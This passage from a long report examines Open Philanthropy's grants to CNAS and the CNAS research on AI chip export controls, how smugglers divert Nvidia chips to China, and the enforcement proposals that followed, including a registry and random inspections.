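# Open Philanthropy's funding of CNAS research on AI chip security

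## AI chip export controls, how they are evaded, and the two organisations

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank whose technology program studies, among other subjects, how the United States can keep advanced AI chips out of China. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has supported CNAS since 2017 and has been a major funder of its work on AI. CNAS has published estimates of how many chips smugglers bring into China, proposals for stopping them, and designs for security features on the chips. Congress and the Commerce Department have taken up some similar ideas. Whether a grant paid for a given report, whether officials used the report, and whether it changed policy are separate questions.

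### Why the United States controls AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, puts its share at 80 to 95 percent. Developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips wired together, so it matters both how fast each chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with the others.

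The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, imposed them on AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mainly military reasons. BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous weapons, and refine calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS said China was also using AI to track its own citizens.

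From then on, anyone sending a chip above a set performance threshold to China needed a licence, and BIS announced that it would refuse most applications by default, which in practice made this a ban. The requirement also covers re-export, so a Malaysian company that sends a controlled chip on to China without a licence breaks the same rule as an American company that ships it there directly. Most AI chip smuggling consists of this kind of re-export, which official texts call diversion.

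The rule applies to all of China, not only its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, traces this to an earlier failure. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the National University of Defense Technology used them to build new supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also gives the military access to the best commercial technology. A rule that covers only military buyers achieves little if other Chinese buyers may be buying for the military.

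### Two chips that passed the test

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met two criteria. The first was a score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second criterion was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. CSIS read this as an attempt to cover only chips designed for networking in data centres and exempt the powerful processors in games consoles.

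Nvidia's A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and transfers 600 gigabytes a second. The government had told Nvidia of the coming restriction by letter some weeks before the rule appeared. Euronews (2022) reported that by early November Chinese server makers were already offering a substitute called the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which matters because the rule also covers chips that a user could reprogram to reach the higher rate.

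Nvidia did the same with the H100, the successor to the A100, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. Both sales were legal without a licence because the rule covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds, and these exceeded one. Grunewald and Fist estimate that Chinese buyers lost only 10 to 30 percent of computing performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop its V3 and R1 models, which drew worldwide attention around the turn of 2025. Many commentators took those models as proof that export controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist answer that DeepSeek bought its chips before October 2023, when the controls were still too loose to have had much effect. They seem right about the timing, but they are also conceding that for a year the controls had little effect on China's AI developers.

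### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later by dropping the data transfer test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips below the old threshold could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip needed an export licence if its processing performance score was 4,800 or more, regardless of its data transfer rate, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

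Under a single threshold, buyers could have found another workaround by combining many smaller chips, so BIS added a measure called performance density. This is the chip's calculation score divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores only 1,600 still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, meaning its logic fits into about 270 square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is. It separates new, efficient designs from old ones that need more silicon to reach the same score. Exporters to China must notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection before shipping a band of weaker chips or the most powerful gaming chips.

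Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the new limits, and the US government first restricted and then permitted its sale in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, so its 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Everywhere else, an exporter now needed a licence if it knew that a company headquartered in China was a party to the deal. According to CSET, BIS would probably reject an application to send H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese firm Alibaba, probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud, and decide case by case on one for a German subsidiary of China's Tencent.

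Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 43 countries for which a licence was required, so a seller could ship H100s to a Malaysian company without one, provided the seller did not know of a Chinese party behind it. A smuggler therefore had to hide the Chinese party from the seller.

### Why BIS depends on exporters

BIS writes the regulations, decides on licence applications, keeps a blacklist of foreign organisations (the Entity List), and investigates violations. It covers every American export with both civil and military uses, to every restricted destination, and has fewer than 600 employees, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS officers may investigate inside China.

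So the seller makes the first check. BIS expects exporters to screen buyers, notice warning signs ("red flags") and report violations. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives sellers little reason to check carefully. Breaking the rules is a crime only if the exporter does it wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to. A company that makes only the minimum checks and learns of no violation is therefore fairly safe from punishment.

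The way AI chips are sold makes it easy for sellers not to know who ends up using them. Nvidia mostly supplies its chips to companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build them into servers. Those companies sell the servers to data-centre operators, either directly or through distributors and resellers. There may be several firms between Nvidia and the final user, each of which has checked only its own customer.

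Nvidia rejects the suggestion that it gains from illicit trade, which it has said would burden its business. It has also said that it insists on compliance from its customers and partners. Fortune (2025), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that in late 2024 Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had the servers they had bought.

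Even when a seller checks its customers, the checks can fail. The Wire China describes a plea agreement in which a buyer named Hsu admitted arranging, through a company called Hao Global, to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says it was an ordinary sale inside the United States to a customer who had falsified identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. If so, Lenovo's sale was not itself an export.

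### A $120 million order

The Information reported the best-described case of the Malaysian route. Its reporter found that an electric appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each. The order came to 2,400 chips for $120 million, or about $50,000 a chip. At the time, the H100 was the most advanced AI chip Nvidia sold. Grunewald and Fist retell the case in four steps.

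The company first bypassed Nvidia's authorised distributors and ordered from a chip broker in Malaysia. The broker then helped it set up a shell company there, so that the buyer on paper was Malaysian, with no visible link to its parent in China. This hid the Chinese ownership, the only fact that would have required an exporter to seek a licence.

A company with no history may still look odd to a seller about to ship it $120 million of equipment, so the broker helped set up a website and an email address for the shell and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The servers first went there, where any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find them installed at the address on the order. After some weeks, the chips left for the buyer in China.

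The broker had to defeat checks that each took place at a single moment. Someone reviews the buyer's papers before the sale, and someone may inspect the machines after delivery. Nobody in this account was in a position to notice a few weeks later that the chips had moved. CNAS researchers later proposed filling this gap with location verification, which lets a chip's owner show roughly where the chip is at any time after the sale.

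Grunewald and Fist note that a person can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Other smugglers use simpler methods. Chinese chip sellers told journalists that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. People in the trade described merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia who sent servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen.

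The Malaysian account rests on procurement documents and one news organisation's interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors. Smugglers may boast, and no court has tested the account, but American prosecutors have since alleged much the same pattern. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, they alleged that two men used a sham property company in Tampa as a front and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro on charges of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme. The method therefore seems real, but it is much harder to say how many chips travel this way.

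### CNAS and Open Philanthropy

CNAS, founded in 2007, works on American defence and foreign policy. CNAS says its Technology and National Security Program (the "technology program") exists to help American and allied policymakers in the competition with China over technologies such as AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Some of the chip work is also part of the AI Safety and Stability Project, which runs across several CNAS programs. Its aims include preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving how the Defense Department tests AI, and "compute governance", which means using rules about computing hardware to influence who can build powerful AI and how.

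CNAS states that it does not lobby, takes no institutional positions on policy, and keeps sole editorial control over its work. It names its donors on its website every year. Its papers may still recommend a law or a budget, as the June 2025 paper on chip smuggling does. American tax law generally does not treat nonpartisan research as lobbying, even when it ends in recommendations. CNAS papers give the views of their authors, who may work mainly elsewhere. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the June 2025 paper. Grunewald is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Fist directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress and is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. The paper credits Open Philanthropy with making the project possible.

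Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Its main concern about AI is that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, either through deliberate misuse or because their developers lose control of them.

Chips are an attractive place for a funder with that worry to intervene. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, and a government will have trouble finding out who has done so. Chips are physical objects that a handful of companies design and make, and a developer needs a great many of them to train a leading model. A government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could be building a dangerous system, and some means of stopping them. The reasons BIS gave in 2022 concerned China's weapons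 and surveillance, and did not mention AI systems escaping their developers' control. Either concern alone could be a reason to track shipments of chips such as the H100.

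## Open Philanthropy's grants to CNAS, 2017 to 2025

Open Philanthropy recommends grants to Good Ventures, and both publish a short notice explaining each grant's purpose. Between 2017 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended seven grants to CNAS that concern AI wholly or in part. The grants total $14,376,356, and the two largest make up 94 percent of that.

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose | Investigator |
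|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Outreach by Richard Danzig on risks from technology | Helen Toner |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Renewal and expansion of Danzig's outreach | Claire Zabel |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | – |
| 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years | – |
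| – | $24,350 | Planning of possible AI governance projects | Luke Muehlhauser |
| – | $101,187 | Working group on military AI, over 18 months | – |
| Total | $14,376,356 | | |

The total excludes a $250,000 grant for a CNAS report on the lessons of COVID-19. It is based on the amounts Open Philanthropy committed, and part of the 2025 grant is for work CNAS has not yet done.

### The five small grants

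The first grant supported Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had already drafted a manuscript on the dangers of advanced technology, covering biological, cyber and AI risks. According to Good Ventures' *CNAS* (2017), Danzig planned to revise and publish the manuscript, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it shared many of his concerns and thought someone with his background was a "particularly good person to spread this type of message".

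Danzig published the manuscript through CNAS as *Technology Roulette*, which argues that national security officials think too much about staying ahead of rivals in technology. A country that is ahead can still have accidents or suffer what Danzig calls emergent effects, which appear only in a system as a whole and can't be found by examining any one part. Danzig's example is the First World War. Open Philanthropy endorsed this argument in *Georgetown University* (2019), where it explained why it was paying to set up CSET.

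According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* (2018), the renewal was meant to take the same ideas to more American officials and to national security leaders abroad. Danzig also sat on the CNAS board. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc* show that CNAS paid Danzig $240,000 in the year to September 2019 and $190,000 in the next, while most of the board received nothing. The renewal may have funded much of this, since it was meant to support Danzig's work, but the filings do not show which donors funded which payments.

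Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* (2020) records a grant for work by Paul Scharre, who then directed one of CNAS's programs and is now its executive vice president and director of studies. He later reviewed drafts of several of the chip reports. Open Philanthropy also made a small planning grant for CNAS to explore possible projects on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

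The working group on military AI brought together technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy wanted them to look at confidence-building measures, steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. Carnegie Corporation of New York also funded this kind of work at CNAS. Its grant listing, *Center for a New American Security*, includes a 2018 grant for a project on AI and international security, and grants in 2021 and 2023 for unofficial talks on AI among experts from nuclear-armed states. So Open Philanthropy did not bring CNAS into AI policy on its own, though it later paid for a much larger programme.

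### The two large grants

The July 2022 grant was more than five times the size of the five small grants combined. Open Philanthropy first announced it as $4,816,710 over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2022), updated in April 2024, lists it as $5,149,398.

The difference is $332,688. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a conservative-run website about nonprofits, lists a 2024 gift to CNAS of exactly that amount from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation holds money for donors and pays it out on their advice. The profile also lists a $250,000 gift from the foundation in 2021, which matches the COVID-19 grant. The extra money for AI governance almost certainly reached CNAS through the foundation too. Adding up the grants from such a list can easily give the wrong total, because this payment does not appear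 under Open Philanthropy's name and the $8,324,325 grant of 2025 appears twice, under Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy awarded the 2022 grant about three months before BIS imposed its chip controls on 7 October, so the grant cannot have been a response to trouble enforcing them. CNAS published its first paper on chip smuggling in October 2023, fifteen months after the award.

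By 2025, however, CNAS had published several papers on chips, and Open Philanthropy could see what kind of work its money supported. It renewed the grant and increased it by 62 percent. That looks like approval of the programme as a whole, but it is not possible to say how much the chip research influenced the decision.

Good Ventures describes both the renewal and the grant before it as support for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance". Both grants fall under Open Philanthropy's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Chips, export controls and smuggling do not appear in any of the seven stated purposes. But AI governance is broad enough to include work on chips, and a grant proposal usually contains more detail than a public notice, so CNAS and Open Philanthropy may well have discussed the subject.

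Open Philanthropy used to explain its grants at greater length. It gave its reasons for the first Danzig grant, which provided $260,000 for his outreach. It also published a long account of its 2019 grant to start CSET, including its worry that heavy government involvement in AI, and especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". The notices for the two large CNAS grants, which committed $13.5 million to AI governance, run to two or three sentences each and contain no reasons.

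The notice of the 2022 grant does not name an investigator either. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled two of the small grants, is the most likely candidate. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) describes him as the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking.

### Which chip reports credit Open Philanthropy

The evidence that this money paid for chip research comes from CNAS. Grunewald and Fist credit Open Philanthropy in their June 2025 paper on chip smuggling, which is part of CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project.

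The same two authors wrote the October 2023 working paper on smuggling. CNAS published it under the same project, with the same line thanking Open Philanthropy (CNAS 2023).

InfluenceWatch lists the subject of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant as "AI Security and Stability Program", which is the CNAS project's name with one or two words changed. The grant therefore appears to fund the project that produces the papers.

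Janet Egan, a senior fellow in the CNAS technology program, wrote a third report with the same credit, *Global Compute and National Security*, published in July 2025, a month after the smuggling paper. Egan (2025) argues that the United States has relied heavily on restricting chip exports and should now do more to promote American AI infrastructure abroad, with safeguards.

Two reports from 2024 deal with security features on the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the first, which CNAS (2024) published in January. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, describes it in *Secure, Governable Chips* as a collaboration with CNAS. Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri wrote the second, which CNAS (2024) announced in December and which covers the chip supply chain. Both came out during the three years of the 2022 grant, and Fist is also an author of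 the two smuggling papers. Open Philanthropy is therefore a likely source of money for both reports, but the overlap of authors and dates does not establish who paid for them.

Open Philanthropy does not fund all of CNAS's research on chips. In another report on semiconductors, CNAS thanks the US Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis instead. CNAS evidently credits funders project by project, so its credits to Open Philanthropy are more informative than a standard line on every publication would be.

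Even so, a credit of this kind establishes only that Open Philanthropy supported the work, not how much it paid. The June 2025 paper appeared near the end of the 2022 grant's three years, so that grant probably paid for most of the research, but the $5.1 million also had to cover other AI work at CNAS. Nobody outside the two organisations can say what the smuggling estimates cost, or whether CNAS would have found another funder for them.

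### Editorial control and the grant's share of revenue

CNAS backs its claim of editorial control in writing. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it sends an acceptance letter for every contribution of $250 or more. The letter states that the gift is conditional on CNAS keeping its intellectual independence and full control over any content the money helps fund. With occasional exceptions, CNAS refuses anonymous gifts. It also refuses money from social-welfare organisations that engage mainly in politics.

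CNAS also promises donors that it will use their money "in accordance with their wishes". The two commitments are compatible if the donor chooses the subject and the researchers reach their own conclusions, which seems to be how CNAS understands them. The choice of subject still matters a good deal, because a donor that cares about chips can fund more research on them, and so draw more attention to them in Washington, without editing any report.

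A donor can also choose researchers whose views it already likes. Open Philanthropy gave its "broad alignment" with Danzig's concerns as the main reason for its 2017 grant. An acceptance letter doesn't prevent this, because the donor already knows roughly what the researcher believes and is free to write. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy altered a finding in any CNAS report. Choosing researchers for their views is a more realistic concern, and it applies to most research that private foundations fund.

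The size of the grants matters too, since a think tank has more to fear from losing a large donor. Good Ventures paid CNAS $1,918,660 for AI policy and governance in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch. That is about 14 percent of CNAS's total revenue for the year to September 2024, which ProPublica lists as $14,063,810. Adding the $332,688 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation brings the share to 16 percent. Both percentages are approximate because Good Ventures and CNAS may report on different twelve-month periods.

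The 2025 grant is larger. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to about $2.8 million a year, which equals a fifth of CNAS's 2024 revenue and nearly half of its salary spending that year. CNAS runs seven research programs, so the technology program probably depends on Open Philanthropy for much more than a fifth of its funding.

Open Philanthropy's share of CNAS's revenue depends on the accounting method. CNAS's revenue rose from $11.5 million in the year to September 2021 to $18.7 million in the following year, when Open Philanthropy made the July 2022 award. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income when the funder promises it. If CNAS did so here, Open Philanthropy supplied about a quarter of its revenue for that year. The yearly payments are a better guide to how much CNAS relies on the money.

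### Chip makers, cloud companies and defence contractors

Open Philanthropy is one of CNAS's many donors, some of which have a direct commercial interest in chip policy. CNAS lists its donors in bands by amount given. For the year to September 2024, the top band of $500,000 and above includes Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The band has no upper limit, so the list doesn't show that Open Philanthropy gave close to $2 million.

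Google gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Nvidia, Qualcomm, Meta and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. So did Amazon's cloud business, which CNAS lists separately from Amazon. Intel gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together, these chip and technology companies and their trade association gave at least $1.8 million, about as much as Good Ventures paid in 2024.

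In return for their funding, CNAS offers corporate partners private seminars with national security leaders and briefings on particular issues. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also mentions opportunities to participate in selected research initiatives.

Several of these donors would bear the cost of CNAS's recommendations. Grunewald and Fist want chip companies to check their customers more thoroughly and add location verification to their products, and Nvidia would have to do the most. CNAS published these recommendations while taking Nvidia's money, or at least within a year of taking it. Egan's report is closer to what a company selling chips abroad might want, since it recommends supplying more computing power to partner countries, yet it credits Open Philanthropy. Egan also recommends stronger enforcement of export controls, so the two papers do not contradict each other, but the pattern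 does not fit a simple account in which each donor gets the conclusions it wants.

Defence money is an older and broader influence on CNAS. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Boeing each gave at least $100,000 in the year to September 2024. InfluenceWatch, citing the Think Tank Funding Tracker database, reports that CNAS received $6,665,000 from Pentagon contractors and $3,985,000 from the US government between 2019 and 2023. The contractors' money was about a tenth of CNAS's revenue over those five years. Taiwan's representative office in the United States also gave at least $100,000, and Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

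These donors may help explain why CNAS presents chip controls mainly as a matter of competition with China. In the report that Open Philanthropy paid to finish and promote, Danzig warned officials against this preoccupation with technological superiority. Egan's stated aim, by contrast, is to preserve the American lead in AI. Open Philanthropy may have come to accept the competition framing as useful, or it may tolerate it because the resulting policies also help governments know more about where AI chips are. In either case, it has not imposed its own vocabulary on CNAS.

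### Co-authors and shared funders

Several organisations have published on chip smuggling and chip security. They overlap considerably, so their agreement can look like more independent confirmation than it is.

IAPS is the closest to CNAS. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which IAPS published on 4 October 2023, sets out possible smuggling routes and quantities. CNAS published the working paper by Fist and Grunewald on 24 October. IAPS says in its *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that the CNAS paper builds on the IAPS report. Because the two papers share an author and material, they amount to two versions of one line of research, whoever paid for IAPS's part. The same is true of the January 2024 report, which the two organisations released together.

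The Institute for Progress, where Fist works, is a Washington think tank for science and technology policy. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in Kindora's grants database, lists the institute's advocacy affiliate, IFP Action, among the fund's repeat recipients. The institute therefore has some tie to the funder, although money for an affiliate is not the same as money for the institute's research.

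Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million, seven times its AI-related grants to CNAS. It gave $55 million to launch CSET in January 2019 and a further $8 million and $38.92 million in 2021. Helen Toner, the investigator of the first Danzig grant, left Open Philanthropy and became CSET's first director of strategy. CSET gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in the year to September 2024.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that also publishes on AI chips. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put part of it into research for policymakers on emerging technology and security.

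How much the shared funding matters depends on the claim. Anyone can check CSET's explanation of which chips need a licence against the regulation, so it makes no difference who paid for it. An estimate of how many chips smugglers moved in a year is harder to check, because it depends on the researchers' judgment about scattered and unreliable evidence. If CNAS and IAPS give similar numbers, a reader should count them as one estimate. Support for the same policy from CSET, RAND or the Institute for Progress counts for more than agreement between CNAS and IAPS, because different people did the thinking, but one funder helped put all of them in a position to do it.

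Stronger corroboration has to come from people outside this group who gathered information independently, such as the journalists who interviewed smugglers and the prosecutors who needed evidence that would stand up in court. Nvidia's records would be better still, though the company has an interest in how large the problem appears.

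## The first smuggling forecast and enforcement proposals, 2023 to early 2024

For most of 2023, outsiders knew about AI chip smuggling only from a few news stories about small sales, which Grunewald and Aird collected in a report for IAPS that October. Reuters had spoken to vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could easily supply small numbers of A100s at about $19,000 each, nearly double the usual price. The vendors said they bought stock left over from Nvidia's big shipments to American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed someone with four H100s.

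Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), a commentary also posted on the CNAS website, mentioned 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips in China in the same sentence as small businesses smuggling them. Grunewald and Aird thought most of the A100s in China had arrived legally, before the controls of October 2022. They guessed that hundreds of chips were smuggled in 2023, with a 95 percent range of 25 to 5,000.

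### How many chips smugglers could move

Because there was so little smuggling to measure, Grunewald and Aird estimated how much was possible. They "somewhat arbitrarily" chose 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations as the level at which smuggling would partly defeat the controls. By one outside estimate, OpenAI used about that many A100s to train GPT-4. Grunewald and Aird thought that many chips a year could sustain one leading Chinese AI lab for at least five years or so.

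A smuggler has to buy the chips somewhere and then get them into China. Grunewald and Aird thought buying them was harder, because so few companies make the chips. A big order attracts less attention in a country with believable demand, so Singapore is a better place to buy than Laos. Weak rule of law, a government that isn't aligned with the West and a large Chinese-speaking population also help. To get the chips into China, smugglers would want a country that has busy ports or airports and already trades heavily in electronics with China. The ten countries they considered most likely were India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

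They expected smugglers to falsely label the goods and use ordinary commercial freight, probably by air. An eight-chip H100 server weighs 123 kilograms. By their figures, an Airbus A380 could lift about 550 of them, so six flights would carry more than 25,000 chips.

Grunewald and Aird then described two possible smuggling schemes for 2025. In one, many shell companies place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. In the other, smugglers run a few real cloud companies that buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, keep some of the chips for paying customers and send the rest to China.

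| | Shell companies | Cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 3 for each cooperating distributor | 2 in total |
| Chips per buyer per year | 100 | 8,000 |
| Share sent to China | All | 80% |
| Share lost on the way | 2% | 2% |
| Central estimate for 2025 | 1,500 | 14,000 |
| 95 percent range | 10 to 190,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
| Chance of more than 25,000 | 13% | 33% |

For the shell companies, they started from 21 distributors, assumed growth by a factor of 1.7, and gave each distributor a 60 percent chance of selling to a shell at any given time. Multiplying those central values gives about 6,300 chips, four times the published estimate. Their simulation must have assigned a high probability to the scheme nearly failing, which fits its lower bound of 10 chips. The same multiplication for the cloud companies gives about 12,500 chips, close to the published 14,000.

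The number of distributors comes from Nvidia's website, but Grunewald and Aird present the 60 percent and the number of shells as guesses. Their overall estimate for 2025, which also allows for smuggling being harder in practice than it appears, was 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000 and a 20 percent chance of exceeding 25,000.

The estimate also assumes that people with ties to the Chinese state set out to smuggle on a large scale, and that the United States adds no countermeasures. Grunewald and Aird acknowledged that these assumptions make the estimate higher than their best guess of what would actually happen. Leaving out new countermeasures was reasonable, because a forecast that already counted on them would make them look unnecessary.

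### The CNAS forecast

The CNAS working paper followed later in October 2023. Fist and Grunewald based its forecast on simulations of the same two schemes but stated the result more loosely, saying that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Under various plausible assumptions, the simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The top of that range is about 4 percent of the AI chips Fist and Grunewald expected the world to produce in 2025. They asked readers to take the numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible", which is about as much as the method can support.

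Their argument that smuggling would grow depends less on the simulations. The American performance threshold was fixed, while the best chips' performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, so the gap would widen between the chips China could buy legally and those available to everyone else. Smugglers would also have many more controlled chips abroad to divert.

Fist and Grunewald set a much stricter goal than the 25,000 chips in the IAPS report. They wrote that, ideally, smugglers would get only tens or hundreds of chips into China each year, well below what a single AI lab needs.

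### Four recommendations

Fist and Grunewald looked for measures that would still work as the number of chips grew, need no new money from Congress, and act at the point of sale. They then consulted export control experts in government and industry and made four recommendations.

They first proposed that BIS pilot a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where any chip was supposed to be. Exporters would report each sale, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would select a sample and tell the owners to mail those chips at short notice to a US Commercial Service office, where staff would check each chip's identity and look for tampering. They hoped the deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China.

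The number of inspections follows from a short formula. If N chips are missing from a stock of S, the number needed for a probability p of picking at least one missing chip is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 out of a million chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being where it should be. The chance that 229 randomly chosen chips are all in place is 10 percent. Checking that many every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. This would add little burden for data centres, since Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 100 of every 2,000 chips fail and need replacing each year.

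The sample is small because it only needs to detect very large losses. This makes it poorly suited to the goal of keeping smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. At the same rate of inspection, the chance of detecting a loss of 500 chips within a year would be only about one in five.

Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million if BIS used its existing inspectors. A full programme would cost $10 million to $12 million a year. Of that, $9.9 million would pay for 33 staff, and the rest would cover equipment, a reserve of 100 replacement chips and about $200 per inspection. Going from 500 inspections a year to 5,000 would add only $900,000.

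Fist and Grunewald's second recommendation, aimed at the cloud-company scheme, was that the Commerce Department consider a new licence or reporting requirement for large orders. BIS would normally approve the licence, but could require the exporter to visit the buyer's premises, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and bind the buyer by contract to get a BIS licence before reselling. To save work, BIS could review each buyer once and then allow unlimited sales to it. Much of the work would fall on exporters. Fist and Grunewald did not estimate the cost.

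The third proposal was for the United States to encourage nine countries on the IAPS list to check buyers themselves. In 2021, BIS carried out only about 1,000 such checks worldwide, across all controlled exports. According to Grunewald and Aird, it had one export control officer in Singapore, who also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. BIS could train local officials, and the United States could offer something in return through a trade agreement. This proposal has no cost estimate either, and Grunewald and Aird warned that such agreements can take years.

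Finally, Fist and Grunewald asked Congress for about $57 million a year in extra funding for BIS, starting in fiscal year 2025. About $45 million, a figure they took from CSIS, would pay for better data, tools and staff, and the rest would pay for the registry and inspections. The request fits poorly with their preference for measures that need no new appropriations. But BIS's core budget had grown by only about 2.5 percent after inflation since 2020, and its total 2023 budget of $191 million was smaller than that of the National Endowment for the Arts.

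Grunewald and Aird had high confidence only in the registry and the larger budget. They guessed that these two measures and four others would cut the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less.

### The February 2024 comment to BIS

BIS invited comments on its October 2023 rule, and CNAS researchers submitted theirs on 21 February 2024. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) draws on both 2023 papers.

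They first asked BIS for an explicit strategy, so that existing and possible US controls on chipmaking equipment, AI chips, supercomputers, cloud services and AI models would all serve the same goals. The goals matter because they determine how hard enforcement is. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, and BIS might notice that many going missing. A leading specialised model, such as one that writes code or steers a robot, might need only tens or hundreds. Developers could also train many of those models fairly cheaply on gaming chips that the rule did not control. If BIS wanted to stop both kinds, its task was far harder than the rule reflected.

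On enforcement, the researchers again argued for a registry with random inspections and also proposed new country groups. BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. The new groups would reflect the risk of AI chips being diverted, so that BIS could treat a likely transit country differently from a low-risk one.

They also answered a question from BIS about how to define a "data center" chip, which the 2023 rule treats more strictly than a gaming chip. They assessed the definition BIS had proposed and told the agency that the problem was "to some extent intractable". Gaming and data center chips can do much the same calculations, so a definition has to rely on things like how the maker designs and markets the chip.

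### The CSIS alternative

In April 2024 CSIS published a different plan, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas 2024). It treated chip smuggling more like the smuggling of drugs or conflict diamonds than like a technical problem. CSIS paid for the work from its general funds, with no direct sponsor.

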